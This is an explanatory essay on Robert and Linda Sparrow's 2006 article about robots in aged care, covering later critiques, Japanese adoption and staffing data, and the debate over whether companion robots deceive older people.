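# Robert and Linda Sparrow on robots in aged care: "In the Hands of Machines?" and the replies to it

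## What is the paper, and what did it say robots could do?

Aged care, the Australian term for elder care, is the paid or family care of frail older people, at home or in a residential facility. By the early 2000s, engineers and journalists were proposing robots for nearly every part of it, from lifting people out of bed to keeping them company. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) reviewed these proposals in *In the hands of machines?* and rejected most of them, because they doubted the machines would work and thought many of the uses would be wrong even if they did.

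Robert Sparrow is a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne who had already written about robot pets. Linda Sparrow was an independent aged-care consultant in the same city. The journal *Minds and Machines* published their article, *In the hands of machines?*, in August 2006. It has been cited 373 times, according to its page on the journal's site.

"In the Hands of Machines?" responded to the way people were promoting robotics. Sparrow and Sparrow observed that researchers without military funding kept justifying their work by the ageing of the population, as if robots were the only way to cope with it. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Nurse Gadget patrols the wards" and "Robot to keep elderly from going senile". An American company, Acrotek, was advertising a "MentorBot" that would remind an elderly relative to take pills and ring the family if the relative wandered off. Australians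 over 65 made up 13% of the population in 2001, and official projections put the share at 24.5% by 2042. Sparrow and Sparrow accepted these figures but disputed that they justified turning to robots.

The Sparrows were concerned with the quality of care rather than the engineering, and any prototype they examined would soon be out of date. They therefore asked what each task demands of whoever performs it, and then whether a simpler device could already do it. The proposed robots had four roles: servant and physical helper, cleaner, monitor, and companion.

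### Lifting, washing and fetching

A robot servant like those in science fiction would fetch drinks, open doors and steady a person who was walking. A stronger version would help staff to bathe residents and to lift and turn those who cannot leave their beds. Sparrow and Sparrow objected that robots of the time could not reliably find their way around a house, let alone handle the objects in it. A machine strong enough to lift a person would be heavy and powerful enough to crush someone by falling over or swinging an arm, which is why factories keep industrial robots away from people. It would also have to be waterproof, and it would have to be very reliable, because a robot that broke down halfway through a lift would be worse than no help. Meanwhile, walking frames, scooters and powered wheelchairs already helped people move about, and many homes had mechanical equipment for lifting, turning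 and bathing. Sparrow and Sparrow concluded that robots were "exceedingly unlikely" to play a significant part in such work in the near to medium term.

Twenty years later, robots are only now becoming able to do the bed-to-chair lift unaided, and in a laboratory. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot called AIREC that picked up a medical mannequin from a hospital bed, carried it to a wheelchair and set it down with nobody intervening. Several Japanese robots had moved real people between 2006 and 2015, but a caregiver had to lift the legs and make the fine adjustments. AIREC learned its movements by trial and error in simulation, and the team then replayed them on the physical robot.

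The mannequin was 155 cm tall and weighed only 15 kg. The robot did not adapt its movements to what happened during the replay, and the same replay sometimes failed. To hold a 50 kg person, each shoulder motor would need to supply about 375 newton-metres of torque, and AIREC's are rated at 220. Miller and colleagues think the strength problem can be solved, since stronger motors exist. They are more worried about safety. The old concern about crushing still applies to a robot that learns, because a typical neural-network controller comes with no guarantee that a small change in the situation won't produce a dangerous movement.

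They also consider why anyone would build a humanoid when a robotic hoist or a bed-mounted transfer system could do the lifting. They answer that one mobile machine could do many care tasks and could accompany a person away from the bedside. This is a reasonable hope for a later machine, but it does little to answer the 2006 objection as far as lifting is concerned.

Care homes have bought simpler equipment. 厚生労働省's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026), a survey by Japan's health ministry, received 6,875 replies from care providers between September and November 2025. Among residential services, 15.8% had transfer aids and 26.2% had bathing aids. Among services that visit people at home, the figures were 2.4% and 2.2%. The ministry's "transfer aids" are either powered suits that a carer wears or machines that a carer operates, so all of them need a carer. Of the 903 providers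 that had acquired transfer aids, nearly one in five had stopped using them.

Special nursing homes, which give long-term care to people who need help with eating, washing and using the toilet, have gone further. *2025年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026) reports a survey of 935 of them, carried out in November and December 2025 for the Welfare and Medical Service Agency, a public body that lends to such homes. Of these, 25.2% had transfer robots and 14.2% had bathing robots.

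Fetching has proved easier for robots than lifting. Chen (2026), in *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern*, describes a care home in Wuzhen, in eastern China, where a service robot takes a meal to a resident who needs care. Another resident says that robots bring meals and medicines. The article is promotional and comes from a Chinese state outlet, so it is evidence that homes now use such robots but much weaker evidence of how well they work.

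Whether the forecast held depends on what counts as a robot. It has held for twenty years for machines that would do a carer's physical work on their own. Powered aids that carers operate have spread further than the article's tone suggests, though the Sparrows could fairly reply that such aids are more like hoists than like robots that work alone.

### Cleaning

Sparrow and Sparrow were more hopeful about cleaning. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers were already on sale in 2006, and cleaning requires a narrow range of movements in fairly regular surroundings. They thought robots might be good enough to do this work within two decades, and expected that hospitals and care homes might then adopt them.

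The Sparrows had reservations about using cleaning robots around older people. Older people's homes are often full of possessions gathered over a lifetime, which make it hard for a wheeled robot to get around. Care homes are tidier, but a frail resident could trip over a low robot and be hurt. There was no cheaper gadget that could replace the cleaning robot, so the alternative was a human cleaner, who may also be one of the few people a resident talks to.

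Those two decades have now passed, but the forecast is hard to check. The health ministry's categories of care technology cover transfer, mobility, toileting, bathing, monitoring, communication and several kinds of software and training equipment, but not cleaning. The largest recent survey of the sector therefore cannot show how many care homes use robots to clean their floors. As for private houses, Miller and colleagues complain that their field focuses on household automation at the expense of physical care, but that does not show whether a robot can yet handle a cluttered flat with an unsteady occupant.

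### Keeping watch

A monitoring robot would detect when someone had fallen or become ill and call for help, which might let people stay in their own homes for longer. Robots faced their strongest competition in this role, because cameras, alarm buttons and the alert pendants that many older people wear already did part of the job. Sparrow and Sparrow saw two ways a robot might improve on these devices. It could move about and let a carer look in from a distance, and some people might prefer an occasional visit from a machine to a camera on the wall. Or it could detect on its own when a person was in distress, which would require large advances in sensing and artificial intelligence. Even then, they expected software using data from worn or implanted medical sensors to do round-the-clock monitoring more efficiently.

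The Sparrows' forecast about monitoring has proved the most accurate of their technical forecasts. Monitoring devices are the most common of the Japanese aids for direct care. According to the health ministry, 47.2% of residential services had them in late 2025, up from 30.0% in fiscal 2022. Of the special nursing homes that 溝川 surveyed, 70.6% had monitoring equipment such as pressure and vital-sign sensors, while 18.5% had anything the survey classed as a monitoring or communication robot. Among providers using monitoring devices, 40.4% had replaced fixed night rounds with visits that depend on the resident's condition, and 35.8% had made their night rounds less frequent. Only 3.1% of home-visit services used such devices.

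Figures on the spread of "care robots" can mislead when cited against the article, because a good part of what Japanese statistics record as robot adoption is similar to the technology that Sparrow and Sparrow expected to make robots unnecessary. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes using the government's list of robot types, which includes monitoring systems. On that list, 26% of the homes had a robot of some kind. Monitoring robots were the most common, in 14.9% of homes, followed by transfer robots in 7.7% and bathing robots in 2.9%. About four in five homes then had a non-robotic special bathtub.

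Companion was the most ambitious of the four roles. Robot pets such as Sony's dog Aibo had sold well, and the press often suggested them for lonely older people. The Sparrows suspected that owners soon grew bored with them, but their main objection was a moral one, about deception.

### The price of a robot and the price of a carer

Advocates of care robots promised savings on labour. Sparrow and Sparrow called themselves "extremely cynical" about this and gave a half-joking reason. Care workers earn very little, and from those wages they feed themselves, travel to work, look after their health and raise the next generation of workers. A robot's owner has to pay for the equivalent of each. Robots would therefore have to become far cheaper to compete, and if local workers ran short, employers might well turn to migrants first.

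Evidence from Japan supports much of this. Eggleston and colleagues report that care workers there earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. By then prefectures were subsidising robots, typically paying half the price up to 100,000 yen, but most homes still had none. In late 2025, 85.8% of the special nursing homes without robots gave the purchase price as a reason for not having them. Over the same years Japan opened new visa routes for foreign carers, and the share of special nursing homes employing foreign staff rose from 44.9% in 2021 to 65.1% in 2025, by 溝川's count. In the 2017 data, however, homes with robots were more likely than the rest to employ foreign workers, so homes have not treated the two as alternatives.

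The devices cost less than one might expect. In the ministry's survey, a transfer aid costs about 570,000 yen on average, or roughly 500 hours of work at Japan's 2025 average minimum wage of 1,121 yen. A monitoring device costs less than half as much. A bathing aid costs 3.3 million yen, or about a year and a half of full-time work at the minimum wage. But if a transfer aid needs a carer to operate it, the home must pay for both the device and the carer.

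But the comparison with wages has a weakness, because it assumes that there is a worker to hire. In 溝川's survey, 64.0% of homes were short of staff, by an average of 5.5 people each. If nobody will fill a post, a robot no longer has to cost less than the low wage attached to it.

### Three separate claims

The survey of roles supports only the first of the article's three main claims, that robots will mostly fail at the work. Part of that claim is about mechanical ability, and advances like AIREC weaken that part. The other part is about what Sparrow and Sparrow call emotional labour, the conversation, sympathy and support that go with washing or feeding someone. They think almost every care task includes some emotional labour, so a robot that washed a person flawlessly could still do the job badly by leaving it out.

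Their claim about human contact starts from the opposite assumption, that the robots work. They argue that managers under financial pressure will use robots that can lift or clean to run a home with fewer staff, so residents will see less of other people. This worry becomes more pressing as the engineering improves, because a robot that can't do these jobs replaces nobody. The claim is in some tension with their doubts about cost, since a manager has no reason to replace a carer with a more expensive robot. But it is only a claim about how managers will use robots if the sector does adopt them.

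The Sparrows also claim that using robots as companions is wrong in itself, because the comfort a robot offers depends on a person mistaking what the machine is. Neither better technology nor generous staffing would answer this objection. A more convincing robot makes the mistake easier to make, and a robot companion in a fully staffed home would still deceive its user. The claim assumes that robots have no real feelings. The Sparrows think machines are highly unlikely to come to have genuine emotions, but grant that if they did, there would presumably be nothing wrong with befriending them.

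The Sparrows would still let robots help staff lift and turn people confined to bed, or carry trays of meals and medicines, provided that neither the number of staff nor the hours they spend with residents falls. They think remote monitoring may even be welcome where constant visits would intrude. They would put any proposed use to a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people studies the question with experts before giving its view.

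The condition about staff is hard to check. The director of the home in Wuzhen told Chen that bathing a bedridden resident used to take two carers and now takes one with a mobile shower system. She says the staff can use the time saved to talk with residents. If the staff do so, the shower is the sort of machine that Sparrow and Sparrow would allow, but they suspected that few homes would keep the second carer.

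## Would robots reduce older people's contact with other people?

Sparrow and Sparrow predict that robots would reduce older people's contact with other people. For many frail older people, they argue, the only regular visitors are the workers who lift, shower and feed them or clean their rooms. A machine that takes over one of these tasks also removes a visit, unless somebody arranges another. In care homes and hospitals the cleaners often provide much of the conversation, and for someone living at home the cleaner's company may matter more than the cleaning. Australian figures from the 1990s showed that older people who lived alone spent over 79% of their waking time by themselves.

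### From lower costs to fewer visitors

The argument assumes that contact with other people matters, and a good deal of research supports this. Sparrow and Sparrow cite studies linking social engagement to lower mortality and less depression in old age. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, add evidence on dementia. Among 2,513 Japanese-American men, those whose social life shrank between middle and old age had a higher risk of dementia. Among 823 older people in Chicago, the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease over five years. Such studies can't fully rule out that early, undiagnosed dementia makes people withdraw. Laboratory work on stress avoids that problem. In one experiment, men reacted less strongly to a stressful test when their best friend was with them.

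Staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care facilities, and homes had few ways to raise more from subsidies, fees and bonds. A manager who has to save money will therefore look for savings in staffing. The sector already paid its nurses up to 25% less than hospitals did, and publicly funded home-care programmes were setting strict limits on each person's hours.

Robots could supplement existing staff and help them give better care. They could also let the same staff look after more residents, or let fewer staff look after the same number, and Sparrow and Sparrow count both as replacing human contact. The Sparrows expect robots to replace human contact rather than supplement staff, whatever the designers intend, because many managers in an increasingly commercial sector will cut staff to the minimum needed to keep their market share.

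They then imagine a home in which robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents. Nobody from outside ever needs to speak to the residents except relatives and community service workers. The Sparrows call this a dystopia and grant that roboticists are not aiming for it. But they also object to much smaller reductions in contact. They argue that contact is often minimal already and that any further reduction would be "indefensible".

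Taken literally, this claim is too strong, since the Sparrows also accept remote monitoring where visits would be intrusive. It is more plausible if limited to contact that a person wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. A person who loses such contact also loses some say in how things are done. A resident can tell a cleaner where the furniture should stand and have another person take the wish seriously. The Sparrows think a robot could carry out the same instruction without giving the resident a sense of being in charge.

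### Prescott's falling trees

The roboticist Tony Prescott (2013), in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, replied that this is a slippery-slope argument. It objects to a harmless step, such as automating the housework, because of where the step will lead. He accepts that such arguments can be sound if there is good evidence for every link, but thinks people overestimate how likely long chains are to hold. If each falling tree in a forest has a 90% chance of knocking over one neighbour, on average only ten trees fall, counting the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10), though one might expect the whole forest to be flattened. The chance that the first tree brings down at least fifty more is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200.

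Prescott lists four conditions that would have to hold for robots to leave older people isolated, though he doesn't claim the list is complete. The first is that robots would have to work without human supervision. He thinks this is unlikely except in the very long term, and expects people and robots to work in teams. But a care home can lose staff long before then. If one carer supervising a robot does the work of two, the resident sees one person fewer.

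Robots would reduce contact only if homes also failed to make better use of the remaining carers. Prescott expects carers relieved of cleaning to have more time for conversation, and thinks that managing robots could make care work more professional and better paid. He adds that people with advanced dementia now receive very high levels of care but may not benefit most from company, so robots could free carers to talk with those who would benefit more. This suggestion would take contact away from the people least able to complain. It is also hard to reconcile with research the Sparrows cite, according to which people still need others when their memory and reasoning fail.

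The prediction that contact would fall assumes that older people would do nothing to make up for the loss. Prescott finds this odd, given that they are staying active for longer and are increasingly comfortable online. Telepresence robots, which carry a video call and let the caller steer, could let friends and relatives visit people who cannot go out. An active 70-year-old could plausibly make up for lost contact, but this is less likely for a bedridden resident whose only company is the staff. Sharkey and Sharkey also worry that someone who can visit their mother by robot will be less likely to visit her in person.

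Finally, governments, companies and charities would have to consider human contact unimportant enough to let it disappear. Prescott doubts they could, because older people vote and their numbers are growing. But contact can disappear without anyone thinking it unimportant. The Australian programmes that rationed home help in 2006 did so because demand exceeded supply.

Prescott does not give the probabilities needed to judge how unlikely the bad outcome is. If each of his four conditions had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold 66% of the time. At 50% each, the figure would be 6%. The conditions are also not independent, because a shortage of money makes a manager more likely to buy a labour-saving machine, keep the savings and resist calls for more staff.

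The larger difficulty for Prescott is that the Sparrows predict only that people will see somewhat less of each other. They describe the all-robot home to draw out the reader's intuitions. Their prediction is like the loss of ten trees in the forest example, which happens even though the forest is not flattened. Prescott's objection therefore works against the claim that aged care is heading for total automation, but much less well against the claim that it will lose some hours of human care.

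### Robots that get people talking

Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that robot pets can help people socialise by giving them something to show and discuss. Their main evidence is a 2006 study of Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to petting and sound. Kazuyoshi Wada and Takanori Shibata videoed a group of care-home residents with Paro and found that they talked more with one another, while physiological measures indicated less stress. Backbiting, which had been part of some of their conversations, also decreased. A 75-year-old woman who had been taciturn before the seal arrived, according to a friend, became more cheerful and talkative. In another study, an 84-year-old man with the after-effects of a stroke spoke much more to his children once he had an Aibo robot dog.

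These results show a gap in the 2006 argument, which is mainly about contact with staff and includes little about what residents can offer each other. The reported benefit also does not depend on anyone mistaking the robot for an animal. But Sharkey and Sharkey are cautious about research on robot pets in general. Some studies compare having a robot with getting no extra attention, and a visitor who chatted and held the person's hand might do far more good than the robot. Novelty may also explain part of the effect. Residents of one Japanese home lost interest in a talking robot called ifbot after about a month, and the home's director said stuffed animals were more popular.

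Paro also does no physical work, so it gives managers little reason to cut jobs, though a lifting or cleaning robot might give them one. The Sharkeys see a different danger in companion robots, that relatives will think the robot is enough company and feel less guilty about staying away.

### Sparrow's later answer

In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) returns to the all-robot home, now imagined as a windowless building that no outsider has entered for five years. He does not expect such a home ever to exist, but he argues that robots will move aged care towards it even if engineers don't want that. Prescott's charge fits this version better than the original. Sparrow also supplies more of the causal links that Prescott had said were missing.

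Sparrow argues that any useful robot could replace a person, because a person could have met the same need. Even a telepresence robot takes the place of somebody's physical presence. Homes will regularly buy robots once they can do a task more cheaply than a person, and the effect on human contact will then depend on whether homes spend the savings on human company. Sparrow calls it naive to think they will. He says private providers in Australia have a record of cutting services to the legal minimum, and charities and public bodies that compete with them for funding must make similar cuts. Governments have been restricting welfare budgets for decades, and an ageing population weakens the tax base just as more people need care.

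The point about usefulness shows only that robots could replace people. A person could do the job of a sensor that monitors a bed all night, but no ordinary care home would pay someone to sit beside every bed. The economic points are stronger because they apply to charities as well as companies.

Advocates of robots usually say they are needed because there will be too many older people and too few workers. Sparrow replies that robots can solve that problem only by doing work that people would otherwise do. He quotes John Kelly, co-author of a workforce paper for an Australian association of care providers, who hoped that technology would reduce the number of people needed, "possibly by 5 per cent". In Sparrow's view, anyone who promises to solve the shortage without reducing human contact is at best naive and at worst duplicitous.

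This is a fair reply to people who make both promises, but it leaves open what to compare the robots with. Suppose a home with ten carers grows from thirty residents to forty-five and can't find more carers. If robots fill the gap, nobody loses a job. Each resident gets less human time than before, though perhaps no less than they would without the robots. Prescott has this sort of future in mind. He cites projections that the European Union will go from 28 people over 65 for every 100 of working age in 2010 to 58 in 2060, and points out that overstretched human carers already neglect and sometimes abuse people. Sparrow compares robots with what a society could offer if it spent the money on better wages and other reforms. Much of their disagreement depends on whether better pay would bring in enough carers.

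### What happened to staffing in Japan

Japanese nursing homes have used robots long enough to provide some evidence. Eggleston and colleagues used the 2017 survey of 857 homes to estimate how robots affect staffing. Homes with robots were larger and better equipped, and more of them had a personnel manager, so simply comparing them with other homes could mislead. The team therefore used an instrumental-variable method based on differences in subsidies. Prefectures planned to subsidise anything from no robots to 1.16 per nursing home, and homes in the more generous prefectures were more likely to have one. If the subsidies affected staffing only through robots, the extra staff in those prefectures would be due to the robots.

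By this method, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28%, nurses by 39% and total staff by 26%. The growth was entirely among non-regular staff, who have flexible and often part-time contracts with fewer benefits. Homes had about 12 non-regular care workers on average, and adoption roughly doubled that. The estimates for regular staff were negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. About a third of homes reported that keeping staff was a problem, and robots made managers less likely to report this.

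An increase of a dozen care workers is surprisingly large for equipment of this kind. The simple comparison had shown only 3–8% more staff in homes with robots. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes with trouble recruiting may be the ones that turn to robots, which would hide the benefit in a simple comparison. That is possible. But an earlier analysis of 2017 data, summarised by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, also used the subsidies and found little causal effect on overall staffing, but higher turnover among regular care workers. Because the results vary so much between analyses, they are weak evidence of how robots affect staffing.

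The data also do not follow the same homes from before they bought robots to after, because the survey covers a different set of homes each year. The comparison is therefore between staffing levels in 2017, although Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an account from the Stanford centre where Eggleston works, describes it as a comparison of staffing trends.

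Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, did follow homes over time, with surveys in early 2020 and 2022, and their figures are more modest. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they report that a 10% increase in robots was associated with 0.24% more staff. Homes had an average of 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses. Staff also left less often. Demand rose for part-time and less experienced workers but fell for experienced ones, as Lee explains in Engineers Ireland's *Study using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention*. These are correlations, and well-run homes may be better at both buying equipment and keeping staff.

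None of this looks like the replacement that the Sparrows called inevitable. But they were worried about contact, and the number of staff is a poor measure of it. Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours worked, and they acknowledge that total staffing may not have changed if homes hired several part-timers in place of one full-timer. Homes with more monitoring and transfer robots also had more residents, according to the Cato Institute brief, so the extra staff may have had more people to look after.

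### Time with residents

The evidence on what staff do with their time is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that as robots took over a larger share of lifting, mobility and communication tasks, care workers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, as Prescott predicted. But if visits also became shorter, residents could still have less conversation, even with a larger share of each visit spent on these tasks. None of these studies measured time spent in conversation or asked residents whether they felt less alone.

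A Japanese government survey, reported by Eggleston and colleagues, comes closer. Of the workers who had used monitoring robots, 32% said the robots reduced the number of visits to residents' rooms, and 42% said they eased the psychological burden of the job. Some of the lost visits may be ones that the Sparrows were willing to give up, since many residents would rather sleep than have someone check on them at 3 a.m. Still, a device could reduce visits even in a home that has cut no jobs.

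Bodily care seems to have improved. Lee and colleagues found fewer pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when someone lies too long in one position, and less use of restraints in homes with robots. ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, reports in its commentary on the same research, *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), that ulcers fell by 26% and night-time accidents by 7%. These figures count against the idea that homes were using robots to neglect people, since preventing ulcers takes regular attention. Mobility robots, which help residents move about by themselves, were associated with more falls. The Cato Institute brief suggests that frail people have trouble when they try to move about more with unfamiliar machines. It does not report whether a carer was nearby when they fell.

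Conditions in Japan also made the prediction less likely to come true. Eggleston and colleagues studied homes that are non-profit by law and charge prices set by the government, and 72% of them were in prefectures that subsidised robots. Care employers had about twice as many openings per applicant as Japanese employers in general. A robot that fills a vacancy doesn't replace a carer, and managers who cannot find enough carers have good reason to keep the ones they have. The Sparrows were writing about Australia, where a third of residential facilities were run for profit. For-profit homes with plenty of applicants might use the same robots to replace carers.

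### Rules on staffing

The law can limit how far robots replace staff. Japanese nursing homes must have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. Eggleston and colleagues found that homes were well above this minimum in 2017, with 1.2 residents per care worker or nurse in long-stay homes and 1.5 in those offering rehabilitation. These averages count part-time staff the same as full-time staff, which exaggerates the margin. Still, many homes apparently could have cut staff legally but had not. Since they cannot compete on price, they compete partly on how good their care appears to be, and having visible staff probably helps.

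If Sparrow is right that Australian providers cut staff to the legal minimum, that minimum matters even more in Australia. A high minimum would prevent much of the replacement of staff by robots that he fears, and a government that lowered it for homes with robots would encourage that replacement. Even so, requiring a certain number of staff does not guarantee that any of them will stop to talk. Sharkey and Sharkey propose limiting how long a person can be left with only a robot for company. They also suggest that a companion robot could track how much its owner sees other people and alert carers when this drops too low, although that would mean recording a good deal of the owner's private life.

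## Can a robot care for someone, and is it wrong to let them feel that it does?

Sparrow and Sparrow note that writers on robotics usually put words such as "friend" and "emotions" in inverted commas, and they think this is sensible. One reason is that roboticists have a long record of exaggeration. Another is that many people share an intuition, which the Sparrows admit may not be defensible, that only living things that evolved can have such qualities. But their main reason is based on what caring for someone involves.

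### Shared frailty

Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that no set of instructions could fully specify what it is to care for someone. A carer has to respond fittingly in all sorts of situations, perhaps by taking a person's hand, stroking her brow or wiping away her tears. These gestures make sense because human beings are fragile and die. Sometimes the only fitting response to a friend's suffering is to weep, which acknowledges that we are frail in the same way. A robot with an expressive enough body might copy the gesture, but it could not acknowledge a frailty it doesn't share.

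This argument is more persuasive about care for the dying than about everyday care. If a carer notices that a resident is cold and fetches a blanket, the resident gets warm whether or not the carer has thought about mortality. The Sparrows could answer that fetching the blanket is a service and that caring is the concern behind it. That distinction is reasonable, but it means the argument shows only that a robot leaves something out, not how much the resident loses.

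The argument also depends on robots having no inner life, since the Sparrows see nothing wrong with befriending a robot that has real feelings. In a footnote they add that robot friends would probably always be a poor substitute for human ones, and they take this intuition as a sign that robots will never fully have such feelings. The intuition is weak evidence, because it may come from the robots people have met so far.

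### A companion with an off switch

Sparrow (2002), in *The march of the robot dogs*, argued that friends and pets are absorbing in large part because they make demands that come from their own needs, often at inconvenient times. A dog's greeting pleases its owner partly because the dog needs her, and families fondly retell how it ate the figurines off the wedding cake. Manufacturers therefore programmed robot pets to sulk when their owners neglected them, but they also sold them as less trouble than animals. Sparrow and Sparrow see a dilemma for designers. A robot that its owner can pause whenever she likes is a thing and not a potential friend, but one she can't pause loses much of its advantage over a cat.

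The dilemma is less acute in a care home, where staff may decide when to bring out the robot and many residents could not look after a cat anyway. But the robot's demands still don't come from any need, because a robot that seems to sulk is not unhappy. So the dilemma also rests on the claim that robots have no feelings.

In 2006 the Sparrows thought no existing robot could simulate emotion well enough to interest a normal adult for more than a few hours. Elsewhere in the same article they gave the limit as a few weeks, which is closer to what happened with the talking robot ifbot, which held residents' interest for a month. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, cite research in which adults grew attached to robot vacuum cleaners and remote-controlled bomb-disposal robots. Neither machine is built to simulate emotion, so the Sparrows may have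 been wrong to think that attachment depends on how well a robot simulates it.

Ifbot also drew its conversation from a stock of stored patterns. Today's chatbots have no such limit, so the remark about a few hours no longer describes what machines can do. According to Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, companies now promote chatbots and avatars as substitutes for social contact, particularly for older people. Sharkey and Sharkey worry about the opposite problem, that undemanding company will be too attractive. They fear that a child whose robot always listens and agrees may come to prefer it to other children, although they admit that there is little evidence for such long-term effects.

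### The deception argument

Sparrow first made the argument about Sony's robot dog Aibo, which the company advertised as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". About 90,000 people had bought one, and he suspected that most of them thought they were buying a clever toy. He had no objection to that. Giving an ageing relative an Aibo for amusement was, he wrote, on a par with giving her a television or a spinning top. He objected to offering it as a companion. With the additions that he and Linda Sparrow made in 2006, the argument runs as follows:

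1. Robots have no feelings and cannot care about anyone.
2. People who feel loved or cared for by a robot, and benefit from that feeling, do so because they believe, consciously or not, that the robot has feelings.
3. People have a duty, though a weak one, to see the world as it is.
4. Most people want to be loved and cared for, and not merely to believe that they are.
5. The robot therefore does not give them what they want, and the false belief may leave them worse off.
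6. To intend such a deception, even for the sake of someone's happiness, is to treat that person as an object to be managed.

Designing or supplying robots for this purpose is therefore wrong. Sparrow adds that selling a robot may be wrong if one can foresee that people will deceive themselves about it, even if nobody intends them to.

### Does the comfort depend on a false belief?

*Granny and the robots* replies most directly to the second premise, arguing that people can enjoy treating a robot as alive while knowing that it isn't, much as a theatre audience suspends its disbelief. Some benefits, such as having something to show visitors, need no pretence. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh notes that most of us accept that people respond emotionally to characters in films and games, which are just as artificial. He asks why the artificial origin of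 a robot's "emotions" should matter if someone enjoys the exchange.

Sparrow anticipated something like this. He expected owners to know that their pet was a robot. If they still say they love it as they would an animal, he argued, they must hold mistaken beliefs at a subconscious level. No evidence could count against this answer, because he takes an owner's affection as proof that she is deceived, whatever she says about the robot. Yet people who cry at a film do not usually believe, even subconsciously, that someone has died.

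Research on what people believe about robots is hard to interpret. *Granny and the robots* describes how Sherry Turkle and colleagues showed children the machinery inside two robots at MIT. The children still regarded the robots as "sort of alive" and capable of friendship. The Sharkeys suggest from this that older people might also keep the benefits after learning how a robot works. But it may equally show that the false belief survives the explanation, as Sparrow feared. In another study, preschool children gave similar answers about an Aibo and a stuffed dog, yet they were rougher with the stuffed dog and tried more often to get a response from the Aibo. If what people say about a robot can differ from how they treat it, asking older people whether they think it has feelings will not establish what they believe.

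Trials with older people mostly measured how they felt. In a 2008 trial by Banks, Willoughby and Banks, residents of long-term care homes spent time with either an Aibo or a living dog. Both groups became less lonely than residents who had neither, and the robot did as well as the dog. Kanamori and colleagues had found in 2002 that loneliness fell and quality of life rose between early and later sessions with an Aibo. These results count against Sparrow's prediction that a robot pet would bring few of the benefits of a real one. They do not test the premise about false belief, because a loneliness score does not measure what a resident thinks the robot is. *Granny and the robots* also describes the 2008 trial as having no group that received a lifeless toy, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from the robot's lifelike behaviour.

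Sparrow and Sparrow concede in a footnote that robots may amuse people who are not deceived at all. They expect this pleasure to be slight and short-lived, like an interesting view from the window. So the dispute is partly about how much someone who knows what the robot is would benefit. The Aibo results suggest that the Sparrows underestimate the total benefit, but they don't show how much of it a fully informed person would still get.

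Sparrow also responds to people who knowingly play along. In 2002 he argued that owners cannot be kind or generous to a robot, any more than to a rock, because there is nobody to receive the kindness. In *Virtues and vices in our relationships with robots*, he later held that acting out good behaviour with a robot is "at best morally neutral", while enjoying pretend cruelty is a vice. In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) challenges this asymmetry and asks how much illusion it takes to interfere with virtue. Even if Sparrow is right, the moral neutrality of playing along is not a reason to take the robot away.

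### Truth and the experience machine

The argument depends little on the duty to see the world accurately. Sparrow calls this duty weak and allows that some self-deception is useful or even virtuous. He describes the person who loves a robot as foolish or misguided rather than unethical, and saves his moral criticism for the people who make and market the robot. He also accepts that someone may grieve a little for a watch or a settee that carries memories. A widow might grow fond of a robot seal in the same way, because it sat on her lap through a bad winter.

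The fourth premise is much stronger. It comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined in 1974 a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they lay connected to it. Most people say they would refuse, which suggests that they want more from life than pleasant experiences. Sparrow adapts the case to aged care by imagining that we connected our grandparents to a machine that convinced them they were going to parties, ballroom dances and ski slopes, when they were in bed in a drab room with hardly any visitors. They would be delighted, but few of us would call this a satisfactory way to treat them. He adds that if only the feeling mattered, it would be simpler to give lonely people opiates.

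The example is persuasive largely because the machine replaces a whole life. A robot dog that visits for an hour replaces very little, and the person can have real friends as well. The comparison fits better when the robot is a resident's only company. People also want some things that are purely matters of experience, such as relief from anxiety or boredom, and an illusion can provide those. At most, then, the premise shows that a robot cannot satisfy the wish for love, though it might still do some lesser good.

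The robot may also harm the person it deceives. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that people who are mistaken about the world are less likely to get what they want from it. A woman who believes the robot is her friend may stop looking for a human one. That would be a serious loss if she could still find company, but a much smaller one if she had outlived her friends and couldn't leave her bed. Sharkey and Sharkey list more concrete harms. People might neglect their human relationships for the robot, follow its bad advice, or tell it things they wouldn't want its manufacturer to know.

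### Deception without a deceiver

Some critics deny that companion robots deceive anyone. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper argue that deception requires an intention to create a false belief, and point out that Paro, the robot seal, can comfort people who do not think it is a real seal. This is a good reply to Sparrow's 2002 article, in which he wrote about mistaking a robot for a real animal. But it does not answer the 2006 version of the argument, in which the mistake is to think that the robot is kind or pleased to see you.

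Coeckelbergh separates the complaints that emotional robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He rejects the first because current robots have no intentions, and their designers usually want people to communicate naturally with the machine rather than to fool them. He says even deliberate deception can be acceptable, as when we show small children films about talking rabbits, and he thinks the same can be true for people with cognitive impairments. He agrees with the Sparrows that using a robot to reduce human contact is a moral problem, but he does not think it should be called deception.

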